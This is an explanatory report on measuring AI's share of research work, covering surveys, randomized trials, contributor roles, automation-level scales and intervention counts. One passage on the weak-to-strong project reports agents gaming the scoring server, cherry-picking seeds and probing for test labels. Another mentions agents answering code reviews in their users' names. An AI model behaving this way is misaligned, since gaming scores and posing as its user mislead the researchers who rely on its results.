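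One reason for the gap is that people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no speedup on the rest of the week's work, the overall speed multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. This is almost the figure from Anthropic's poll, although AI sped up only four hours of work, which may have had little value.

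Anthropic tried to rule this out by asking only about projects people would have worked on regardless. Respondents may not have applied that restriction, especially when giving a quick estimate.

METR also tested whether each person's answers were consistent. It asked how long the same value would have taken to deliver without AI, and it asked a second question about fractions of value. The answers should have been rough reciprocals, so somebody who said "twice as long" to the first should have said "half" to the second. The two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent, so asking for a share and asking for a multiplier can give different results even with the same respondents.

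Seven people gave multipliers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about its earlier trial, reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

### What METR's trials measured

METR ran that trial between February and June 2025, so its result describes tools that are long out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

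Their belief corresponds to a multiplier of 1.25x and an AI share of 20%, and the measured slowdown corresponds to 0.84x and −19%. AI cannot have written a negative amount of code, so this again shows that the formula does not measure authorship, since an agent may write most of a change and still slow the work down.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers took 4% less (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

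The trial had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. The trial therefore missed some of the cases where AI helps most, and METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound.

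Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not judge how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

It is unclear whether people still overestimate by 40 points. METR's 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure. Repeating that comparison would now require developers willing to give up AI for half their tasks.

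### Biases and their direction

Developers probably report multipliers that are too high because they remember selectively. A developer may remember the function that AI wrote in a minute and forget the hour she spent correcting it. Selective memory affects reported shares of code less predictably, since she may forget a small autocompletion as easily as her own small edit. First impressions can also mislead. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. It checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

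Social pressure can bias survey answers in either direction, depending on what the employer wants to hear. DX's respondents may gain from reporting high AI use, while the pressure in another Anthropic survey may have gone the other way. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It used the answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds.

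Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a capability level in its safety policy. The key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the results would look the same whether every respondent thought the chance was 1% or 40%. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

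METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided of these conversations, but noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result downwards. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The review does not cover the March poll of 130 people, but METR's doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work applies to that poll too.

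Voluntary surveys probably attract people with strong views on AI, which in most workplaces is likely to make the results too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its 2026 survey. Anthropic's March poll was also voluntary, and it told employees to skip the question if they had not made meaningful use of the model, which excluded many whose gain from it would have been close to zero. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because the most enthusiastic users did not take part.

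Background agents make reported AI shares too low. A developer may not think of a file that an agent updated overnight as part of her code, and if no person started the task, nobody may report it. This bias grows as agents become more autonomous. Running agents in parallel also makes time harder to estimate. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

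### Designs that reduce these errors

Diaries reduce the reliance on memory. METR suggests combining careful survey questions with time-use studies, in which people record how they spend their working hours. The diary must be organized by time rather than by task, because a log kept by task may count an hour twice if an agent spends it on one task while the researcher works on another. Asking the researcher at random moments what she is doing avoids this, and it captures the time she spends waiting and checking. Diaries take effort, so the people who keep them may be unusual, and diaries still don't record what agents do when nobody is watching them.

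Asking about sampled commits replaces a general impression with specific cases. An organisation could draw merged commits at random and ask the person responsible for each one who wrote the first version, what people changed, and how many alternatives they discarded. If a fraction p of n sampled commits counts as AI-produced, the margin of error from sampling is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a sample of 400 commits and a share of 50%, the margin of error is five percentage points either way. The organisation has to sample from everything merged, including commits that agents merged by themselves, or it will miss the background work again. Sometimes nobody will know the answer, so "unknown" should be an option. For commits with good telemetry, the organisation can compare people's answers with the tool's logs to estimate how often the answers are wrong.

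Researchers can answer the same questions in a form shown when they merge code, while they still remember the work well. If every merge requires an answer, enthusiasts no longer dominate the sample. But people who merge ten times a day will soon click whatever is quickest, so the form should have no default answer and should probably appear only for a random fraction of merges. Managers should not see individual answers, since researchers would again feel pressure to please them. The form also needs a way to verify that a person filled it in, since an agent could answer in its user's name, as agents did in code reviews on the MIP\* = RE project.

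These designs improve estimates of who wrote the code and what people delegated. They improve estimates of multipliers much less, because even a perfect diary has no week without AI for comparison. To estimate multipliers, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gain more objectively than the people doing the work. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with what they later report. The median respondent in 2026 put the value multiplier at 2x and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

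METR's most demanding proposal concerns a question about how much money people would accept to give up AI for a month. It suggests taking the tools away from some randomly chosen respondents, so that the answers have consequences.

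## Who produced an experiment design or a result

Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would not show who did the research. Agents generated all 126,367 lines of the formal proof in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, but much of the difficulty was in making sure they proved the right thing. For example, an agent had to prove that an operator, built up as a sum, equalled a certain matrix expression. An early draft defined the operator as that expression, so the equality held by definition and the draft proved nothing. Counting lines would include that draft like any other code and leave out the work of the mathematician, a co-author of the published proof, who audited the final theorem statements.

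### The stages of an experiment

Even a small experiment involves at least eight pieces of work, and a person or an AI system could do each of them. The table lists them for the warm-up example and matches each to the closest role in CRediT (the Contributor Roles Taxonomy), a list of 14 roles that many journals use to describe what each author did.

| Stage | In the warm-up example | Closest CRediT role |
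|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The researcher asks whether warm-up length matters | Conceptualization |
| Forming the hypothesis | She expects a longer warm-up to help | Conceptualization |
| Designing the test | She picks one short and one long warm-up | Methodology |
| Writing code | The agent writes 80 lines and she rewrites 15 | Software |
| Running it | She launches two training runs | Investigation |
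| Selecting runs | She keeps both | None |
| Interpreting them | She compares the two results | Formal analysis |
| Deciding to believe the result | She merges the change | Validation, in part |

The agent wrote 81% of the lines, but they all count toward one of the table's eight stages. Calculating a single AI share of the research would require a weight for each stage, and there is no obvious way to choose the weights. Equal weights would give the agent about 10% (0.81 ÷ 8), but much more depends on some stages than on others. For example, the researcher ran each setting only once, so the better result may have been luck. If it was, the mistake was in the design and in her decision to believe the result, and better code would not have helped.

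### Contributor roles for AI

CRediT lets a paper describe each contributor's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting. In the warm-up example, the agent would be lead on software and the researcher supporting, and she would hold every other role alone. A reader learns much more from this than from "AI wrote 81% of the change".

The scheme works less well once an agent does more than write code. Conceptualization covers both the question and the hypothesis, so a person who chose the question and an agent that proposed every hypothesis would have the same role. The scheme has no role for choosing which runs to keep. Roles also apply to a whole paper, so a paper with forty experiments has one entry for methodology even if an agent designed thirty of them.

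Declared roles can also be inaccurate. Human co-authors can object if a colleague claims their work, but an agent normally has no say in the declaration. A researcher could therefore overstate her own contribution, or a company that sells the agent could overstate what the agent did.

### The weak-to-strong project

Agents proposed the hypotheses and people chose the question in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It labels the training data, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

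performance gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The two efforts were not equivalent, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also put in only about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days.

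Anthropic says that the agents designed every experiment and that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role. Wen and colleagues describe more human work than that. They chose the two models, built the datasets, removed patterns the agents could have exploited, wrote the scoring rubric, and supplied helper functions and working code for the older methods. They also gave each agent a different research direction to start from.

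Those directions seem to have mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes them as deliberately vague. For example, the researchers suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internals and that another change how much weight each training example received. Without such suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69%, almost three times the human baseline. A few vague suggestions may therefore have added 28 points or more, although the researchers ran only one team of nine agents in each condition, so some of the difference could be chance. More human direction was not always better, since the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

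The agents also selected among their own runs, sometimes improperly. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one trained many copies of a model with different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), kept the copy with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents worked out the correct labels for some test examples by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Anthropic says people detected and disqualified such entries, so people made the final decision about which results to believe.

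The 97% may still be somewhat too high, because the agents had unlimited submissions and could adjust their methods to the test data. On new datasets, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, that trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had recovered 78%, so Anthropic may never have tested the best method in production.

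The five attribution rules would divide the credit as follows.

| Rule | What AI would get credit for |
|---|---|
| Any AI involvement | The whole 97% result, and the 23% baseline too if the researchers used an AI assistant |
| Agent made the commit | All code that the agents submitted themselves, but none that a person later copied into another repository |
| AI-written lines that survive to merge | The agents' own lines in the winning method, but not the helper functions it relied on |
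| AI work with no human editing or selection | Nothing on a strict reading, because people disqualified some entries |
| AI chose the task | Nothing if the task is the research problem, and every experiment if the task is the individual test |

The last row shows how "agents designed every experiment" and "people directed the research" can both be true of the same project. None of the rules credits people for the scoring rubric, even though it determined the agents' goal.

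### Choosing the next step

The weak-to-strong agents had a score that showed whether an idea worked. Most research has no such score, so somebody has to judge what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude models on this skill using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

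These percentages are hard to apply to research in general because Anthropic included only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

A rough calculation combines the two results. Let d be the fraction of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and assume that all her other decisions are strong ones and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Then

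share of decisions where the judge prefers the model = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions were a detour, the judge would prefer the model 24% of the time. More than 68% would have to be detours for the model to come out ahead. Real decisions fall between the two extremes, so these numbers show only how strongly the result depends on which moments Anthropic picked.

Another limitation is that the judge has access to the outcome, so it can favour a proposal that resembles what eventually worked, even if the researcher's choice was sensible given what she knew. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, and some may have led to detours of their own. A Claude judge may also favour ideas that sound like Claude's. The 20% result rules out a blanket preference for such ideas, but not a slight one.

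The comparison is more useful for tracking models over time, since each model was tested on the same moments, but with 129 moments the margin of error on each percentage is between eight and nine points either way. Every test began in the middle of an investigation that a researcher had started, with a problem she had chosen and a record of what she had already tried, so a model that proposes a better next step hasn't shown that it could have directed the earlier work.

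### The enzyme dispute

Accounts of a discovery can easily omit what people told the AI system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) claimed that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The work concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial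 defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the repeats and a neighbouring protein. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said its researchers had only given the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments.

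Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this account. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his group had studied the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The group had not published this, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems. He also pointed out that Claude's agents had used data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed. Another scientist in the field said that many of his colleagues already knew about the systems.

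Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he cannot show Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that people contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished material.

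Mestre prefers an explanation that doesn't require a leak. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Depending on which enzymes were chosen, the examples may have shown the agents what a reverse transcriptase looks like or pointed them towards the right family. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist quoted by Scripps News, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have shaped the instructions, and a count of agents, hours or tokens would not show it.

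If none of Mestre's material reached the agents, he found the repeats first, but they still found them independently. An agent searching the literature would not have found his unpublished work. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by releasing the prompts, the five examples and the agents' logs, but outsiders would still have to take its word about the training data.

The claim also covers only the early stages of the research. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will require people to run laboratory experiments.

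### Attribution by accountability

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that whoever directed a contribution and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, regardless of who had which idea or how much of the work AI did. They define a contribution as a meaningful unit of research and development work for which a person or team is accountable, and which changes an organisation's products or beliefs. This definition depends on the work's purpose and effect, not its size or how it was produced, so one contribution could include hundreds of commits or agent runs.

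This simplifies the cases above. Wen and colleagues would be accountable for the 97%, including any cheating they failed to catch. Anthropic's scientists would be accountable for the claim that the enzyme system is new, and so for checking whether anyone else had already found it.

Like the nuclear quality standard discussed earlier, this rule cannot measure automation, because it always names a person. It can be used to measure whether the accountable people understand the work, though. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to pick contributions and have the people responsible explain them without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If they could not explain a contribution, work on it would stop. If teams could explain 40 of 50 contributions, the pass rate would be 80%. A laboratory where AI designs a third of the experiments and one where it designs nearly all of them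 could both get that score.

Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, but need only good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. The lower standard for findings and analysis seems too lenient for research, because a sound implementation can still produce an unreliable result.

Applying the rule also requires deciding where one contribution ends and the next begins, and who is accountable if one person directed the work and another accepted it. In commit F of the invented codebase, an agent updated a stale file unprompted, and possibly nobody directed or accepted the change. An organisation could count such cases to measure how much of its work no person has taken responsibility for.

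### Discarded runs and negative results

Merged code contains little record of the experiments that failed. Suppose an agent proposes 90 of a team's 100 experiments and a researcher proposes the other 10. The team believes four results, two from each, and merges the code for those. AI's share is then 90% of the experiments but 50% of the merged results. Whether the agent's 88 failures deserve credit depends on whether they ruled out plausible ideas or tested bad ones.

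Discarded runs also affect how much readers should trust the remaining results. If a change has no effect and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing one, then 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false success. A reader who sees only the successful run doesn't know about the other tests. Whoever chose that run helped produce the result, even if they wrote no code. In the weak-to-strong project, an agent sometimes made that choice.

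Agents can keep better records of failure than people do. Wen and colleagues stored agents' findings and code outside the agents' working environments so that no agent could accidentally delete them. They note that the logs include negative results and dead ends. Researchers usually publish only what worked, and ideas they reject in conversation leave no record, so a count based on logs would overstate AI's share of the exploration.

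Under Bodkin and colleagues' definition, a completed experiment such as the unsuccessful production trial can be a contribution even if nobody merges any code, as long as it changes what the organisation believes. In that trial, people adapted a method that an agent had devised. Wen and colleagues suspect that the adapted version didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model and that the method itself may be sound. The negative result could therefore count against the agent's idea or against the human implementation. To tell the two apart, a log would have to record who proposed each run, who carried it out, who abandoned it and why.

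## Rating research tasks by level of automation

An analyst can rate how much of a task AI did instead of naming one author. A rating can cover an experiment's design or an abandoned run as easily as a commit, and it can describe work that people and AI did together. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a six-level scale.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
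| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
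| 5 | Autonomous | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI modelled this project on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. The job closest to a researcher at an AI laboratory lists tasks that are too broad to rate usefully, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list of over sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

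Epoch AI also rated how much current AI systems automate each task, based on its researchers' judgment. It calls this approach "quite subjective" and suggests that others could develop better ones, for example with internal benchmarks.

Rating tasks is difficult partly because the scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people supervise it, and the two don't always change together. In commit A of the invented codebase, an agent wrote 400 lines on request and a person merged them without reading them. The request suggests level 4, but the lack of supervision suggests level 5.

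### The line between "collaborates" and "leads"

Epoch AI's list includes a group of tasks for monitoring training runs, which covers watching runs in progress, catching problems and fixing faulty runs. The repair of one faulty run can be rated as a single task. In a hypothetical case, the loss, a measure of the model's errors, suddenly jumps. The researcher asks an agent to plot the loss and sees that the jump follows one batch of data. She asks the agent to inspect the batch, decides to skip it, has the agent write the code to skip it, and restarts the run. This repair is level 3 because the agent did large pieces of the work, while the researcher decided what to do next and joined the pieces together.

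Now suppose she only asks the agent to fix the run. The agent plots the loss, finds the batch, writes the code and proposes a restart. She tells it to restart from an earlier saved state and approves the result. This is level 4, but the commits may be identical to those in the previous case, so a rater would need the session log to tell the two cases apart.

Many real sessions fall between levels 3 and 4. For example, the agent might find the bad batch and then ask whether to skip it or lower the learning rate. People make decisions at level 3 and correct course at level 4, and the rater has to judge how many corrections amount to close direction.

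The rating also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If plotting the loss, inspecting the batch and writing the fix were separate tasks, the agent would have completed each from a single request, even when the researcher directed every step. One task at level 3 would become three at level 4, and the ratings would leave out her work in connecting them unless the list had an entry for it.

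### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research in *Measuring the pace of AI development*, a September 2026 post that introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. For each week of July, Anthropic sampled 20% of the relevant staff. A Claude agent read Slack messages and internal documents to identify what those people had worked on, and found about 15,000 tasks.

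Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories, averaging about 28 tasks each, and kept the list fixed to compare the same kinds of work over time. An agent then assessed how much of the work in these categories Claude did, and a separate Claude model acted as judge.

The index rated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at "leads" in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above. That total includes the 26%, so more than 64% was at "collaborates" (level 3) and less than 10% was below it. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

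The absence of level 5 ratings depends partly on Anthropic's definition. As Mint describes it, an AI system must identify a problem, determine what work it requires, and develop, test, and deploy a solution, all without people. Epoch AI's wording requires only that AI complete the task end to end with little or no human involvement. An agent that finished a task alone after a person assigned it could therefore reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but not Anthropic's.

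A category can also contain some fully autonomous tasks without reaching level 5. If agents updated ten stale files unprompted, as in commit F, but people requested and approved another hundred updates, a rater would probably put the whole category at level 4.

METR later spent 11 weeks investigating research and development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This supports the finding that nothing had reached level 5, but it is weak evidence about the 26%, since a research assistant could be working at level 3 or level 4. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic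 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make this harder.

### What the 26% is a share of

Calculating a share of work requires a weight for each category. If all 542 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 141 categories. Weighting them by number of tasks or by hours could give a very different result.

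Suppose a team completes 90 small fixes that would each take a person ten minutes, and ten experiments that would each take a person six hours. If agents lead all the fixes and none of the experiments, they lead 90% of the tasks but only 20% of the work measured in human hours (15 out of 75). Weighting by task count or by hours doesn't account for how important each task is.

### Agreement between Claude and staff

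To test the model's ratings, Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff. The model and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. The model was within one level of the staff member in 97% of cases.

These figures seem to suggest that Claude rates tasks better than people do. But a rater who knows nothing about the tasks can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that, whatever the task, 20% of staff would answer level 2, 50% level 3 and 30% level 4. A rater who always answers level 3 matches a randomly chosen staff member 50% of the time. Two randomly chosen staff members match less often:

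0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38, or 38%

This holds for any set of shares. If pᵢ is the share of staff who choose level i, then

Σ pᵢ² ≤ (largest pᵢ) × Σ pᵢ = largest pᵢ

The left side is how often two people give the same answer, and the right side is how often one person gives the most common answer. Comparing two people counts the variation in individual answers twice.

Coming within one level is even easier. In the example, everyone's answer is within one level of 3, so the uninformed rater scores 100%. Two staff members score 88%, because sometimes one says 2 and the other says 4. A rater that has little ability to tell tasks apart could therefore reach Anthropic's 97%.

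Claude's ratings varied, since the index put some work at level 3 and some at level 4. Its ratings may well be closer to a consensus of many staff than any one person's would be. To test this, Anthropic could have several people rate each task from its full session log and compare Claude's rating with the majority's. Reporting the agreement separately for each level would also help, especially how often people agree when Claude rates a task as "leads".

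The three agreement figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. If staff choose Claude's level 59% of the time and a neighbouring level another 38%, their answers must cluster around Claude's. The lowest possible agreement between two staff members comes from splitting the 38% evenly between the levels above and below:

0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19² = 0.42, or 42%

Anthropic reports 35%. The calculation assumes that both comparisons covered the same tasks and that Claude's rating did not depend on which person it was compared with. Chance could explain the difference if the sample was small, since 100 pairs of staff would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The pairs may also have rated harder tasks. Or Claude may have read Slack messages in which the person described the work, in which case the 59% would partly measure how well Claude picked up that person's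 view from the messages.

An error of one level sounds small, but the main figure depends on the line between levels 3 and 4. Suppose 15% of the work is truly at level 4 and 75% at level 3, and the rater confuses these two levels in a fifth of cases. The measured share at level 4 is

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.27, or 27%

A true share of 15% could thus produce almost exactly the published figure, even though every rating was within one level of the truth.

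Staff judgments are also an imperfect standard for checking Claude's ratings, because people often misjudge how much AI contributes to their own work. METR recommended a larger sample and more granular answers for an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and both changes would make the comparison more informative.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much its staff rely on those models, and the company's interests could bias the result in either direction. A high figure would advertise Claude and strengthen Anthropic's case that AI development needs more public scrutiny, while a low one would suggest that people are still firmly in charge. Nothing published shows that these interests affected the ratings, but readers have little means of ruling it out.

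The separate judge is a limited safeguard because two Claude models may share blind spots. If an agent writes a confident summary of a task that a researcher largely directed, both models might believe it. A model from another company would be less likely to make the same mistakes, and outside reviewers with access to the logs would be better still. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

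### Work that leaves no written record

Automation ratings based on Slack and internal documents are likely to be too high where the human contribution was mostly thinking, because these sources contain only what somebody wrote down. A researcher might spend a weekend working out why a method fails, then send an agent one sentence asking it to test a particular fix. The agent replies with a plan, a progress report and a page of results. Anyone reading the exchange would probably conclude that the agent led the work.

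As with surveys, some omissions have the opposite effect. If agents do a routine job so reliably that nobody mentions it any more, it may never be listed as a task.

### New work and a frozen list

Freezing the categories keeps the share from changing just because someone redefined the work. But AI also creates new work, including managing agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A list frozen before such a change would underweight the new work or omit it.

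Suppose a frozen list covers 100 hours of work, of which AI leads 26. Staff then take on 30 hours of a new kind of work that AI does not lead. The index still shows 26%, but the true share is 26 ÷ 130, or 20%. If AI instead leads all the new work, the true share is 56 ÷ 130, or 43%.

Rating February's work against categories drawn from July's work causes a similar problem, because the categories leave out any task that people had stopped doing by July. If they stopped because AI had made the task unnecessary, the index misses that change.

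Epoch AI points out that human researchers need to write memos summarising key takeaways, but AI systems might not if they can share information in other ways. It also warns that AI systems could make progress by methods unlike current human research, in which case a list of tasks based on human workflows would miss what mattered most.

Anthropic could draw up a new list each year and rate one month's work against both the old list and the new one. The difference between the two ratings would show how much of any change in the index came from changing the list. Chan and colleagues propose other metrics that don't require a list of tasks, such as capital's share of spending on AI research and development. That share could rise as computing replaces paid human work, whatever form the work takes, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

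### OpenAI's count of human interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the tokens that the company's coding agents produced in each of Epoch AI's six categories, and measures autonomy by counting interventions. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Because token counts measure volume, they can understate the importance of short outputs, such as advice to abandon a project.

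To count interventions, OpenAI used an AI classifier on tasks that its researchers had given to agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

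The figure covers only successes, so it does not show how often an agent can finish such a task alone. If agents succeeded at 60% of the tasks, and 45% of those successes needed no intervention, they completed 27% of all tasks alone. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes much open-ended research, where success is hardest to judge.

The figure also cannot be converted into a level on Epoch AI's scale. Level 4 allows people to correct course, so a task with an intervention can still count as one that AI led. A task with no interventions may still fall short of level 5, because a person may have reviewed and approved the result. OpenAI's agents could have led nearly all of these tasks, or far fewer than half.

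Two laboratories can compare their counts only if they define an intervention the same way. In the following invented session, an agent repairs a training run over several hours.

| What the researcher does | Counts if only corrections count | Counts if any message or approval after the first request counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives permission to run a command | No | Yes |
| Answers a question about which saved state to use | No | Yes |
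| Types "continue" after the agent pauses | No | Yes |
| Tells the agent that its diagnosis is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes a settings file in her own editor | No | No |

The session has one intervention under the narrow definition and four under the broad one. If the agent's diagnosis had been right, the counts would have been zero and three, so whether the session met OpenAI's threshold of "at least one" would have depended on the definition. Neither count includes the researcher's change to the settings file, which may have been the most important contribution, because it was made outside the session.

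Approvals make a particularly large difference to the number of interventions counted. In the Anthropic study described by Business Today, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, including instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals. If other laboratories work similarly and every input is counted, nearly every long session would include an intervention. A laboratory could then lower its count by letting agents run more commands without permission, even if the agents had become no more capable.

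Laboratories need a common rule for where a task begins and ends. If a researcher spots a mistake the next morning and opens a new session to fix it, her correction may look like the first request of a new task. Defining a task as running from the first request until somebody accepts or abandons the result would avoid this, but an analyst would have to link the sessions.

Longer tasks give people more chances to intervene. Suppose that each hour of a task, measured by how long a person would need, carries an independent 11% chance of an intervention. The chance of at least one intervention in a task of h hours is then

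1 − 0.89ʰ

This gives 11% for a one-hour task, 37% for a four-hour task and 61% for an eight-hour task, although the agent is equally reliable throughout. Two laboratories could report different rates within the same four-to-eight-hour range simply because one had more tasks near the upper end. Baumann and colleagues observed pushback on about half of Claude Code users' prompts, but that rate is not comparable either, because it is per prompt and one task can involve dozens of prompts.

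If a laboratory published the number of interventions of each kind and the length of each task, other laboratories could recalculate the rate under their own definitions. They would also need to know whose work the rate covered. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, whose tasks may need more or less steering than an experiment does.

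## How attribution errors distort autonomy figures

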